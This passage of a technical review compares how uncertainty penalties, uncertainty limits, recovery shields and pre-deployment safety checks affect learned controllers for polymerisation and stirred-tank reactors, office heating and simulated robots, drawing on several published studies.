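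The lutein study's formula for the weight could make this worse, because it divides by each variable's variance in the data. New batches that follow similar recipes tend to reduce that variance, so recalculating the weight after each batch would increase the penalty for leaving the familiar region. Keeping the original scaling would avoid this increase.

Updating also takes longer in a slow process. One two-hour batch doubles the polymerisation reactor's initial data. Each six-day lutein batch adds six rows to the initial 192, so doubling the data would take 32 batches, or more than six months. The culture might change during that time, whereas the simulated reactor had no disturbances and behaved the same way in every batch. Refitting can also lengthen the length scales, which lowers the variance far from any data, so each updated policy needs a new safety check before it controls a batch.

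## Reactor experiments that vary the weight on uncertainty

The lutein study used the same penalty weight in every run. Two simulation studies from November 2026 varied the weight, and in both, the controllers that ignored uncertainty did worse. Chan and colleagues used HOFLON-sGP to start up a polymerisation reactor. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control* (Li and Lee, 2026) applies a method called GP-RL-MPC to the control of a stirred-tank reactor. In both studies, the GP predicts a future return or cost rather than the next state of the process, so only some of the findings apply to a penalty like the lutein study's.

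### What carries over to a model of the process

The variance formula is the same whatever the GP predicts, and with either kind of GP the search favours actions whose returns the model overestimates. Experiments with a return GP can therefore show how the kernel and the weight affect the search.

The values of κ in these studies can't be used for ζ in the lutein study, because κ multiplies a standard deviation in units of return or cost, while ζ multiplies the variance of a concentration. Converting an error in concentration into a loss of return required the Lipschitz constant L, which can't be estimated from these experiments.

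The two kinds of GP also differ in how they model later actions. Chan and colleagues' GP predicts the return if the plant's usual practice resumes after one new action, so its predictions leave out the effect of the controller taking another unfamiliar action half an hour later. Training on a process model includes that effect, but prediction errors accumulate from step to step in the simulated batches. Predicting the return directly avoids this accumulation.

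### A start-up learned from 100 recorded runs

The polymerisation reactor starts at 350 K with no polymer in it. The controller has to raise the polymer concentration to 100 kg/m³ and keep the temperature at 350 K. Every half hour for 100 hours, it sets the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction, and the temperature of the coolant, which can range from 280 to 400 K.

The data came from 100 simulated start-ups under proportional-integral controllers with randomly chosen settings. In all of them, the coolant temperature stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K, less than 4% of the permitted range. The lutein study's data covered the full range of both controls, so an unpenalised controller can reach far more conditions outside the data here than in that study.

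If ε is the sum of the squared relative errors in concentration and temperature, the reward at each step is

50(exp(−ε/0.05²) − ε) + 5000(ε_previous − ε)

The first term is worth up to 50 per step near the setpoints. The second rewards progress towards them and adds up to about 5,000 over a complete start-up, so a perfect run would score a little under 15,000. The recorded runs averaged 10,414, and the best scored 12,327. Chan and colleagues count any run below 6,000 as a failure, which includes four of the recorded runs.

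They trained five critics (models that predict the return) with a Matérn-5/2 kernel and five with a squared exponential kernel. Critics with the same kernel differed only in their random training seed. Each critic controlled the reactor under the same three sequences of measurement noise, giving 15 runs for each combination of kernel and weight.

### Failures and time spent outside the data

With no weight on uncertainty (κ = 0), 13 of the 15 runs with Matérn critics failed, as did all 15 with squared exponential critics. None of the 60 Matérn runs at κ = 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 failed. With the squared exponential kernel, 12 of 15 runs still failed at κ = 0.25, and none failed at κ = 3.

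The study also measured how often the controller went outside the training data. It counts a step as outside if the step's average distance to the ten nearest training records exceeds that of 99% of steps in held-out runs. The table gives the median share of such steps.

| κ | Matérn-5/2, first 20 hours | Matérn-5/2, after 20 hours | Squared exponential, after 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
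| 0.5 | 42% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 32% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 2.5 | not tested | not tested | 79% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 0% | 0.6% |

For the Matérn critics, the return barely helps in choosing among the weights above zero, because the median varied by less than 0.5% from κ = 0.5 to κ = 3, staying between 13,464 and 13,523. Over the same range, the share of early steps outside the data fell from 42% to 7.5%. At κ = 3, the median run's return was also 9% higher than that of the best recorded start-up, so the controller could stay near the data and still improve on past runs by combining good actions from different ones.

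Penalizing uncertainty probably reduced performance little because good operating conditions lay inside the recorded range. After 20 hours, the Matérn controllers kept the coolant between 341.0 and 342.3 K at every weight κ of 0.5 or more. A high κ would reduce performance more on a plant whose best operating conditions lie well outside its recorded range.

With the squared exponential kernel, returns were high at κ = 0.5 and κ = 1, but the coolant temperature changed by several kelvin at every step. At κ = 1 the typical change was 4.3 K per half hour, as large as the entire range in the records. The reward has no term for such changes, and the controller's own penalty on them was tiny. An engineer who looked only at the returns might have chosen one of these weights, although the controller was operating entirely outside its data.

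At κ = 1.5 the coolant changed smoothly, but the median return was only 8,648. Between κ = 1.5 and κ = 2.5, the polymer concentration was off target by up to 4.7 kg/m³, which removes about 60% of the reward for holding the setpoints. At κ = 3 the controller stayed near the data, but it settled with the reactor 2.0 K too hot and an initiator feed of 1.32 kg/h, compared with 1.77 in the recorded runs. This offset lowers the reward by only about 0.6 of the 50 units available per step.

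### How the failures unfolded

Far from its data, a GP predicts the average return in the records. If it predicts below-average returns for all the familiar actions, the search chooses an action on which the GP has no data. In the failed Matérn runs, after a median of 10 hours, the controller set the coolant to its upper limit of 400 K, more than 55 K hotter than in any recorded run. At that setting, the GP's mean and standard deviation equaled their prior values. The hot coolant set off a thermal runaway, in which heat from the reaction speeds up the reaction, and reactor temperatures peaked between 553 and 568 K.

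The failures with the squared exponential kernel were less dramatic. Within about eight hours the reactor reached states where the GP made nearly the same prediction for every action. Almost the only difference between actions was then the small penalty on control changes, and Chan and colleagues explain that the search kept repeating its previous action. The polymer concentration settled near 84 kg/m³, which earns the reward for progress but almost none of the reward for holding the setpoint. This explanation doesn't quite fit their results table, which lists a median coolant change of 5.9 K per step for these runs.

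A larger κ would not help at a state where σ is the same for every action, because subtracting κσ lowers every score equally and leaves their order unchanged. The penalty has to influence the choice of action earlier, while some available actions are still close to the data.

A GP that predicts the next state directly has a similar weakness. A policy trained on its mean could learn that setting the coolant to 400 K takes the reactor straight to the average recorded state, and so to ordinary operating conditions.

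Controllers that learn from the results of their own actions may not need the penalty. Bloor, Savage and colleagues, in *A Subset Selection Strategy for Gaussian Process Q-Learning* (2025), also fitted GPs to the return of a simulated batch reactor, but they used the variance to choose informative experiments and to set the learning rate. After 10 to 30 initial batches and 25 more under the learning controller, they tested it using the GP mean alone, which is equivalent to κ = 0. Starting from 30 batches, it came close to a predictive controller with a perfect model. If an unfamiliar action turned out badly, the next GP included the result. HOFLON-sGP could not correct its errors this way because its data came entirely from other controllers. Learning this way lowered performance in the first five batches, which on a real plant could mean spoiled product.

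### Equal accuracy, different control

The two kernels did almost equally well on the usual checks, but their controllers behaved differently. On five held-out runs, the Matérn critics explained 97.8% of the variance in returns and the squared exponential critics 97.9%. Both were well calibrated, with 95% intervals that contained 94% of the held-out returns. At κ = 1, the Matérn controllers stayed within the data after the first 20 hours, while the squared exponential controllers were outside it throughout that period.

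The held-out runs came from the same family of controllers as the training runs, with the coolant in the same narrow temperature range, so they tested the GPs only near the training data. Thousands of measurements determine the predictions there, and the choice of kernel hardly matters. A few kelvin outside that range, the kernel and its fitted settings determine both the mean and σ.

The maximum size of the penalty doesn't explain the difference. The prior standard deviation was about 481 for the Matérn critics and 380 for the others, which limits the penalty to about 240 for the Matérn at κ = 0.5 and 950 for the squared exponential at κ = 2.5. The Matérn controllers stayed near the data even though their maximum penalty was smaller than that of the squared exponential controllers, which did not.

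The problem seems to have come from actions just outside the data. At the steady states that the squared exponential controllers reached with κ = 0.5, the highest predicted return was 200 to 400 units above the prediction for the recorded actions. The action with that prediction had a σ of about 200, roughly half the prior value, compared with less than 30 for the recorded actions. For a difference in σ of 170, κ has to exceed 1.2 to cancel a false gain of 200 and 2.4 to cancel one of 400. Even then, an action slightly closer to the data, with a smaller false gain and a smaller σ, could score highest. That may be why the best-scoring action returned to the recorded coolant range only for weights between 3 and 5.

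A squared exponential kernel assumes an extremely smooth function, so the predicted mean can continue a trend some way past the last data point before returning to the prior. A slight rise in return near 344 K could therefore become a large false gain at 350 K. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it.

The two groups of critics also differed in more than their kernels. A sparse GP summarises its data, here about 19,000 records, through a smaller set of representative inputs called *inducing inputs*. Chan and colleagues fixed these at the centres of clusters in the data for the Matérn critics, but adjusted them during training for the squared exponential ones. They also used different software for the two groups and trained the Matérn critics for 500 iterations and the others for 200, so they don't attribute the difference in control to the kernel alone. Training all four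 combinations of kernel and inducing inputs with the same software would separate the effects. The experiment still shows that two GPs can pass the same accuracy and calibration tests but need very different penalty weights.

### Replacing the variance with an autoencoder

HOFLON-sGP builds on an earlier method, HOFLON, which predicts the return with 1,600 decision trees that provide no σ. To discourage unfamiliar actions, HOFLON uses an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input is nine numbers describing the state, the tracking errors and the action, which the autoencoder compresses to four. Because it learns from the recorded runs, it should reconstruct familiar combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly. The controller subtracts a multiple of the reconstruction error from the predicted return.

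| Model of the return | Penalty | Failed runs | Highest temperature in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | None | 4 of 15 | 375 K |
| Decision trees | Autoencoder, original weight | 0 of 15 | 364 K |
| Decision trees | Autoencoder, 10,000 times the weight | 0 of 15 | 357 K |
| Squared exponential GP | None | 15 of 15 | 360 K |
| Squared exponential GP | Autoencoder, original weight | 15 of 15 | 553 K |
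| Squared exponential GP | Autoencoder, 10,000 times the weight | 13 of 15 | 378 K |
| Squared exponential GP | 3σ | 0 of 15 | 356 K |
| Matérn-5/2 GP | None | 13 of 15 | 568 K |
| Matérn-5/2 GP | 3σ | 0 of 15 | 356 K |

The original weight makes the penalty small relative to the predicted returns. At one recorded start-up state, the autoencoder's penalty varied by 0.024 units across all possible actions, while the trees' predictions varied by 247. The penalty can still change which action is chosen, because decision trees predict the same return for whole ranges of actions and the penalty breaks ties among them. Runs with and without the penalty differed from the first action onward.

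The evidence that this tie-breaking prevents failures is weak, because three of the four failures without it came from a single set of trees. For another set, adding the penalty lowered the median return from 13,020 to 12,521.

Adding the same penalty to the squared exponential GP made the failures worse. The reactor never exceeded 360 K without the penalty, but all 15 runs ended in thermal runaway with it. Where the GP's prediction was the same for every action, the autoencoder's error alone determined what the controller did. These states were unlike any in the autoencoder's training data, and a network's reconstruction error does not have to grow with distance from the data, so it could favour a dangerous action. The GP's σ is constant far from the data, so it doesn't guide the controller, but it doesn't favour any particular action either.

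The weight on the GP penalty is also easier to set because σ and the predicted return have the same units. The weight on an autoencoder penalty has to convert reconstruction error into units of return, and a weight that works with one model of the return may be useless or harmful with another.

Different inputs confound the table's comparison of HOFLON and HOFLON-sGP, because the decision trees also received the accumulated tracking errors and the GPs did not. Chan and colleagues left these sums out of the GPs because under a new controller they take values that don't appear in the records. Without them, the controller has no explicit way to correct a small persistent error, such as the 2 K offset.

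### How far the start-up results generalise

All runs started from the same state and used the same plant parameters, with only the measurement noise and the training seed varying. The recorded runs also came from the reactor model used for the tests. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a controller goes outside the range of its data, but not what happens when the plant changes, such as when a heat exchanger fouls or a different batch of monomer is used.

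All 15 runs at κ = 3 succeeded, but even if they were independent, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. They are not fully independent, because they share five critics and three noise sequences. The difference between 13 failures and none is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study can't show that failures at κ = 3 are rare enough for a real plant.

Chan and colleagues chose κ = 3 using the squared exponential critics and the same three noise sequences that they used for the final results. It was the smallest weight they tried that kept almost all the later steps inside the data. The good result for that kernel at κ = 3 may therefore be slightly inflated. The choice of κ matters less for the Matérn critics, which succeeded at every weight from 0.5 up, but their kernel and training settings had some tuning in a preliminary study.

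### A stirred-tank reactor with positive and negative weights

Li and Lee simulated a reactor in which a raw material turns into the desired product, which then turns into a by-product. The controller adjusts the flow through the reactor to keep the product concentration at a target that changes every hour, while the feed concentration drifts at random. It uses model predictive control and plans only three steps, or 54 seconds, ahead.

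The GP estimates the cost after those 54 seconds. The controller adds μ + κσ to the cost of its plan, so a positive κ penalises uncertainty and a negative κ rewards it. In each training round, the current controller runs five simulations of five hours each, and Li and Lee fit a new GP to the costs that followed each step. After the first round, the fitting targets are 90% the previous GP's predictions and 10% the new costs, which prevents large swings between successive controllers.

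Across five random seeds, the final controllers with κ = 3 had 77% to 86% less squared tracking error than the same predictive controller without a GP. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of σ, because the controller without a GP ignores everything beyond 54 seconds.

The average error was 0.19 of the error without a GP when uncertainty was penalised (κ = 3), 0.54 when it was ignored (κ = 0) and 0.71 when it was rewarded (κ = −3). The standard deviations across seeds were 0.03, 0.37 and 0.28 respectively, so the penalty also made the results much more consistent. With only five seeds, the difference between κ = 3 and κ = 0 is about two standard errors. The difference between κ = 0 and κ = −3 is less than one standard error, which is too small to show that rewarding uncertainty did any harm.

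However, only the runs with κ = 3 used *policy screening*, which rejects a new controller and stops training if the new controller's error is higher than the previous one's. Screening would prevent the error from rising between accepted controllers at any value of κ. The other runs continued training after their error rose.

When averaging, Li and Lee count each run only up to its first increase in error. This applies roughly the same stopping rule to all three weights but ignores any later recovery. For one seed, the controller with κ = 0 had several setbacks but reached a squared error of 0.39 in the sixth round, lower than the 0.47 for κ = 3. An operator who saved the best controller from each of these runs would have preferred the one without a penalty. Screening all three weights the same way, and continuing after a rejected controller, would give a fairer comparison.

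The study is also a weak test of rewarding uncertainty. Exploration helps when later models learn from the data it produces, but here each new GP used only the latest round's data, apart from what carried over through the previous predictions. The same five disturbance sequences recurred in every round, so the final scores come from conditions the GPs had trained on. The concentrations stayed well within their limits, so the study measures tracking accuracy, not safety.

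Li and Lee warn that the GP's variance "does not directly quantify simulator-plant discrepancy". Their GP learns from simulated costs, so more simulations reduce only the sampling error. If a simulator overestimates a reaction rate by 10%, enough simulated runs will bring σ close to zero even though the predicted cost is wrong. In their experiments, the controller made predictions using the plant's own equations without the random disturbances, so there was almost no mismatch to detect. They recommend testing robustness to mismatch separately.

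The source of the data therefore matters as much as the quantity the GP predicts. Chan and colleagues fitted their GPs to records from the reactor they later controlled, and Mowbray and colleagues did the same with their bioreactor, so σ reflects a lack of data about the process itself. *Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes* allows the training data to come from either experiments or a detailed simulator. With simulator data, Li and Lee's warning would apply to a GP for the dynamics too.

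### Choosing the weight and the kernel

In the start-up study, the right κ depended on the GP, and the right ζ may well depend on it too, so a value copied from another study is at best a starting point, even for the same plant. An engineer doesn't know how large the model's false gains are, but can raise the weight until the controller stays near the data. Chan and colleagues did this with full simulations. Without a simulator, an engineer could calculate the controller's preferred action at each recorded state and count how many fall outside the range of recorded actions. This would not show what happens in new states, but at κ = 0 it might be enough to reveal a preference for 400 K coolant.

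The threshold can be sharp. In the start-up study with the Matérn kernel, it was between 0 and 0.5. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) describes a similar pattern for a legged robot with a neural network model, where policies exploited the model's errors at weights up to 0.5 but not at 1.0. Since too low a weight led to runaway reactions and too high a weight reduced the return by less than 0.5%, it would make sense to start with a high weight and lower it gradually.

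*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) automates that adjustment for policies that must keep a measured cost within a limit. After running the policy in the real environment, the method raises κ if the cost was above the limit and lowers κ if it was below. On a batch plant, each adjustment would take at least one batch, and the first batch would still depend on an initial guess for κ.

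Holding out a region would test the kernel better than holding out random runs. An engineer could train each GP only on steps with the coolant below 343 K, then check its predictions and intervals on the steps above 343 K. A kernel that predicts false gains just outside its data, or gives them too small a σ, would be more likely to fail this test. The test can't check predictions at 400 K, where no data exist, but the false gains in the start-up study seem to have been close to the edge of the data.

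None of these experiments measures how sensitive a policy is to a variance penalty on GP dynamics. *Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes* comes closest, because it compares versions of the controller with and without a variance penalty. Two settings can show whether the penalty matters, but finding a threshold requires more than two. The lutein study's weight was probably well above any threshold for actions far from the data. But the squared exponential critics show that false gains can also occur close to the data, where a variance penalty is much weaker.

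## Experiments that reject actions the model is unsure of

A controller trained with a penalty will still take an uncertain action if the model overestimates the action's reward by enough to outweigh the penalty. The designer can instead set a hard limit on uncertainty. Researchers have used the variance of GP dynamics models to block actions or switch to a backup controller while a process is running, and to reject policies before deployment.

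### A penalty and a limit on the same choice

In the one-point GP, a variance weight ζ of 6 was enough to reject an action that was far from all data and had a false predicted reward of 15. Suppose the false prediction is 20 instead.

| Action | Predicted reward | σ | Penalised reward, ζ = 6 | Allowed if σ must be at most 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the data point | 10 | 0.1 | 9.94 | Yes |
| One length scale away | 12 | 0.8 | 8.16 | No |
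| Far from all data | 20 | 1.0 | 14.00 | No |

The penalty now fails because it is capped at 6. The uncertainty limit blocks the action whatever its predicted reward. In this GP, the limit lets the controlled process move about half a length scale from the data point.

Below the limit, however, uncertainty has no effect on which action is chosen. An action with σ = 0.49 and a predicted reward of 10.1 would beat the one at the data point, although the penalty would have rejected it. If a disturbance takes the process to a state where every action has a σ above 0.5, a penalised controller can still rank the actions, but a controller with a limit has none to choose from. It then needs a fallback that is safe where the model is least reliable.

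### Heating and cooling an office building

*A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2024) tested such a limit on a simulated five-zone office. The team's controller, CLUE, which they first presented in 2023, adjusts the heating and cooling setpoints every 15 minutes. It is designed to save energy while keeping occupied rooms at 20–23.5 °C in winter and 23–26 °C in summer.

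An earlier controller from the same group predicted room temperatures with an ensemble of neural networks. Even with nearly four years of training data, 2.1% of the ensemble's predictions were wrong by more than 2 °C. These large errors averaged about two a day, but they came in clusters, and 68% to 89% of them directly followed another one, depending on the size of the training set. The data came from the building's default controller, which keeps rooms near 17.5 °C at night and 21 °C by day, and the model was least accurate at temperatures that rarely occurred.

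CLUE uses a GP instead. Its squared exponential kernel has 65 settings, too many to fit from a few days of data, so Ding and colleagues start from values fitted to a year of data from each of several other buildings. The fit minimises the squared error of the mean prediction. When the noise variance is zero, the paper's default, multiplying the kernel by a constant multiplies σ² by the same constant but doesn't change the mean. The fit therefore can't determine how large σ should be, so the limit has to be set from past errors.

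An engineer chooses the largest acceptable prediction error, and the software compares σ with the actual error at each recorded time step. It then picks the limit on σ that maximises the number of unacceptable errors flagged minus the number of false alarms. Lowering the limit is worthwhile only if more than half of the newly flagged predictions had unacceptable errors. This rule gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight, which is more suitable for an office than for a reactor. In Pittsburgh, acceptable errors of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 °C led to limits of 0.3, 0.8, 2.4 and 3.5. In Tucson, the limit for 0.5 °C was 1.0, so the limits don't transfer between sites.

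The next table shows how well σ identified errors above 1 °C over the 30 days after the training data.

| City and month | GP: large errors flagged | GP: flags that were correct | Ensemble: large errors flagged | Ensemble: flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, January | 68% | 77% | 74% | 52% |
| Pittsburgh, July | 99.9% | 6% | 16% | 85% |
| Tucson, January | 69% | 34% | 69% | 44% |
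| Tucson, July | 99.9% | 4% | 83% | 49% |
| New York, January | 90% | 30% | 82% | 40% |
| New York, July | 95% | 21% | 81% | 37% |

The GP missed about a third of the large errors in two of the six cases. In two others it caught almost all of them, but nearly all its flags were false alarms. The paper emphasises overall accuracy, which was 88% to 97% for the GP and higher than the ensemble's in every case. But the Tucson figures for July imply that only about 0.2% of the GP's predictions had large errors, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been 99.8% accurate, compared with the GP's 94.7%. Each model was also tested on its own errors, so the GP and the ensemble had different errors to detect.

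At each step, CLUE simulates 1,000 control sequences over the next five hours. It discards any sequence whose first step has a σ above the limit and scores the others by

Σₜ γᵗ(rₜ − λσₜ), with λ = 0.01

If no sequence remains, the default controller takes over for that step. Uncertainty later in a sequence affects only the score. In an occupied room, a σ of 1 lowers the score by just 0.01, the same as a temperature 0.011 °C outside the comfort range. Most of the protection therefore probably comes from the limit and the fallback.

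CLUE reduced comfort violations by an average of 12.07% compared with existing model-based methods, while using a similar amount of energy. Besides data from other buildings, it needed only seven days of data from the building itself. The ensemble needed 50 days to outperform the default controller and another 250 to reach its best performance.

Ding and colleagues also ran CLUE with the same GP but without the limit, the fallback or the penalty. This version had more comfort violations than the full one, so handling uncertainty reduced violations even with the model unchanged. But the experiment removed the penalty and the limit together, so it can't separate their effects. Ding and colleagues are inconsistent about how this version compared with the ensemble, writing in one passage that it did worse and in another that it did better in two of the three cities.

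A plot of one January day shows how the fallback helped. The version without it turned the heating off too early in the late afternoon, then underestimated how much heat the room needed, which caused 135 minutes of discomfort. In the full version, two steps under the default controller prevented this. The default controller had generated the training data, so switching to it returned the building to conditions where the GP was accurate.

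The default controller was active for 26 of the 85 steps plotted. CLUE had fewer violations than the default controller on its own, so the default controller doesn't explain the whole improvement. It would be useful to also test switching to the default controller at random times for the same share of steps. If violations stayed as low, using σ to decide when to switch would not matter.

Tightening the limit from 1.1 to 0.3 in Pittsburgh reduced violations by about 14% and increased energy use by 0.9%.

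### Handing over while recovery is still possible

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) requires the controller to hand over to a backup while the backup can still recover the process. An ordinary thermostat can safely take over an office at almost any time, but in a reactor that is already overheating, full cooling may come too late.

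The method requires a simple backup controller and an *invariant set*, a region of safe states that the system never leaves under the backup. Before the learned policy acts, the computer predicts the state after its action and after each step the backup would then take. Each prediction is approximately a normal distribution, and the computer takes the region within z standard deviations of its mean. The action goes ahead only if every region is within the safety limits and the last is inside the invariant set; otherwise, the backup acts.

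Suppose a reactor must stay below 90 °C, and the backup can hold it anywhere from 70 to 80 °C. A proposed feed rate would raise the temperature to 85 °C, after which the backup would bring it down to 78 °C. For a tolerance of 1 in 100,000, z is about 4.3. If both predictions have a standard deviation of 0.4 °C, the regions reach up to 86.7 and 79.7 °C, so the policy may use that feed rate. If the standard deviation is 1.5 °C, the first region reaches 91.4 °C, so the backup takes over. Unlike with the lutein study's penalty, uncertainty matters here only if it is large enough that the system might break a limit or the backup might fail to recover it.

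The theoretical guarantee bounds the probability of a violation during a run by the sum of the tolerances at each step. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 at each of 1,000 steps, the bound is 10%. This assumes that the run starts in the invariant set, that a bound on the GP's error holds, and that the predictions are close to normally distributed. In one navigation task, simulated states failed a test for skewness at 13 of 21 steps. The skew was small, but tolerances this low depend on the extreme tails of the distribution.

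The proof also has a gap. It applies the tolerance to each predicted step separately, although a recovery succeeds only if all its steps are safe. In the worst case, a 100-step recovery with a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per step fails 1% of the time. Errors at neighbouring steps are usually correlated, so the true failure rate should be lower, but the stated guarantee still needs a correction for the length of the recovery.

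Simulating many recoveries would avoid assuming normality, but it would be slow. Before every action, the computer would have to simulate about 460,000 recoveries without a failure to be 99% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 fail.

Goodall tested the method on ten simulated control tasks with five random seeds each. The comparison included two older shielding methods, MPS and DMPS, which had the exact equations and faced no disturbances, and two learning algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which limit violations only on average. The table gives the final return for six of the tasks, with the share of safe runs in brackets where it was below 100%.

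| Task | GP shield | MPS | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 188 (91%) |
| Balance it while reaching a target speed | 31 | 43 | 65 | 152 (98%) | 171 (81%) |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 91 | 85 | 81 | −30 (99.5%) | 73 (88%) |
| Steer past an obstacle, harder layout | 23 | −2 | 20 | 15 (94%) | 34 (0%) |
| Steer through a non-convex region | 5 | −1 | 4 | 9 (90%) | 33 (15%) |
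| One-legged hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

By the end of training, the shielded policy was safe in every test run on all ten tasks. Earlier in training, it violated the limits because the GPs were still poorly calibrated. On a real plant, this period would be the most dangerous.

Staying safe meant much lower reward on some tasks. With a target speed, the shielded policy scored a fifth as much as CPO, which was safe in 98% of runs. On the hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The backup kept it upright and scored the full 1,000 points. Goodall concludes that performance depends heavily on the quality of the backup and the size of the invariant set. For the hopping robot, the backup came from a linear approximation of the simulator's own equations, so this method may need a fairly good model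 of the dynamics before it starts learning them.

The comparison doesn't include a shield that checks only the GP's mean prediction, so it can't show how much of the safety comes from the variance. After training, the learned policy was still unsafe without the shield. Its training cut off rewards after a violation but did not penalise uncertainty. An uncertainty penalty might teach the policy to avoid situations where the backup has to intervene.

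### Checking a policy before it runs

Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2019), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, check a whole policy before it controls the real system. They extend PILCO, which optimises a policy on a GP model, by calculating the probability Q that a run will stay within its limits.

The GP predicts a normal distribution for the state at each time step. If qₜ is the probability that the state at step t lies in the safe region, then the method sets

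Q = q₁ · q₂ · … · q_T

With 50 steps and a 99.8% chance of being safe at each, Q is about 90%. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent. In practice, a run that is safe at one step is more likely to be safe at the next, so Q usually underestimates the true probability.

Training maximises R + ξQ, where R is the expected return and ξ is a weight. Since Q can't exceed 1, an unsafe policy can still score higher than a safe one if its expected return is greater by more than ξ. Polymenakos and colleagues therefore calculate Q again after training. If it is below the required level, such as 90%, they reject the policy, raise ξ and train again. If Q is well above that level, they run the policy, add the results to the data and lower ξ for the next round.

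Their main test simulated a driver crossing a junction while another car approached. They compared the check against fixed penalties on states where the cars would collide. These penalties don't penalize variance directly, although a wider prediction can overlap more with the unsafe region.

| Method | Trials | Collisions | Collisions per 100 trials | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check, with adjustable weight | 526 | 30 | 5.7 | 8.89 |
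| Fixed weight of 1 | 720 | 614 | 85 | 5.06 |
| Fixed weight of 10 | 720 | 32 | 4.4 | 9.87 |
| Fixed weight of 20 | 720 | 81 | 11 | 9.96 |

The check and a fixed weight of 10 both kept collisions below the permitted 10%. The fixed weight had slightly fewer collisions per trial but a higher cost. However, the check works even without the right starting weight. An engineer who began with a fixed weight of 1 would have had hundreds of collisions before finding a better one, and a weight of 20 was worse than 10. In a second experiment, which used the same form of penalty throughout, a fixed weight of 5 led to 36 collisions in 240 trials, compared with one in 97 when the check was used with the same starting weight.

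A later doctoral thesis by Polymenakos (2020), *Safe Model Based Policy Search*, applied the check to two rooms with a shared air supply. The controller had to heat one room from 15 to 20 °C without letting the other exceed 20.5 °C. Plain PILCO broke the limit in an average of 4.5 out of 5 runs. The version with the check never broke it in 50 runs and had almost the same temperature error (0.95 °C vs. 0.94 °C). A fixed penalty also prevented violations but increased the error to 1.24 °C.

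On a simulated swimming robot with limits on its joint angles, the check reduced the return more. The average best return was 7.6, compared with 10.6 for a weak fixed penalty, but violations fell from 7.4 to 1.0 in 10 runs. A stronger fixed penalty reduced violations to 0.3 but also lowered the return to 4.8.

The check can also reject every policy. This happened in one of the 48 sets of trials at the junction, so no policy ran in that set. Polymenakos explains that the usual cause is a lack of data, which makes the predictions so uncertain that even safe policies fail the check. If no policy runs, the method gets no new data and can get stuck unless someone collects data another way. The check also doesn't cover the collection of the initial data, which came from random control inputs in some of the experiments.

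A wrong distribution can also make Q too high. The method uses *moment matching*, which approximates each prediction by a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance, and predicts the next step from that distribution. In an example from the thesis, states between −1 and 1 shrink rapidly towards zero, while those outside stay where they are. If the starting state has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.6, about 20% of runs start outside and stay there, but moment matching predicts that almost all runs will end up near zero.

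Polymenakos avoided this approximation and derived intervals that contain the required share of the GP's trajectories, but the intervals widen quickly. In a test with a car on a hill, the 90% interval for the car's speed grew from ±0.02 to ±0.6 over five control moves, and 0.6 is more than the predicted speed at any of those steps. The derivation also assumes that the real process is a draw from the GP, so the intervals don't allow for other errors in the model.

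### Costs and requirements

| Design | When it acts | What it needs besides the GP | Example of its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on σ, as in CLUE | At every step | A fallback that is safe at any time, and past errors to set the limit | 0.9% more energy with a tighter limit |
| Recovery-based shield | At every step | A backup controller and its invariant set | Half the return of a shield with exact equations on one task |
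| Check before deployment | Once per policy | Safety limits in a simple form, and a known range of starting states | Almost none for the two rooms, 28% less return than a weak penalty for the swimmer |
| Penalty on variance | During training | A suitable weight | Depends on the weight |

A check before deployment would be the easiest to add to the lutein study, because it would not need a backup to take over during a batch. Mowbray and colleagues could refuse to deploy any policy whose F, their estimate of constraint satisfaction, is below the target. But the check would not help if a batch went wrong after it started.

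A limit on σ would have suited the polymerisation start-ups of Chan and colleagues. Set at half the prior value, it would have blocked the jump to 400 K coolant in the failed Matérn runs. The proportional-integral controllers that generated the data could have served as the fallback, provided they took over before the reactor was too far from familiar conditions.

A limit prevents a false reward from overriding σ, but it doesn't correct σ. Like a penalty, it doesn't protect against gradual changes in the plant. σ can also fail when the plant hasn't changed, as shown by CLUE's missed errors in Pittsburgh and the early violations under Goodall's shield.

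Designers can combine a penalty and a limit, so that the policy learns to stay near the data and the fallback handles the exceptions. CLUE uses both, but its penalty is too small to test whether a policy trained with a penalty would need the fallback less often.

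## Evidence from neural network models in offline reinforcement learning

Most tests of uncertainty penalties have used simulated robots, with neural networks in place of GPs. The usual benchmark is D4RL, a collection of recorded data for offline reinforcement learning. In its most common tasks, three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, must move forwards quickly. Each robot has several data sets. "Random" data come from random actions, "medium" data from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data from that policy's earlier training, and "medium-expert" data from a mixture of medium and expert policies. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 100 matches an expert.

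### How an ensemble estimates uncertainty

An *ensemble* is a group of neural networks trained on the same task and data but from different random initial weights. Here, each network predicts the next state as a mean and a noise level. Training brings the means close together where data are plentiful, but they can differ where data are scarce, so their spread serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

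*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways of turning the predictions of a neural network ensemble into a penalty. MOPO (Yu and colleagues, 2020) uses the highest noise level that any network predicts. MOReL (2020) uses the largest difference between any two networks' predicted means. A third option, the ensemble variance, is the average of the networks' noise variances plus the variance of their means.

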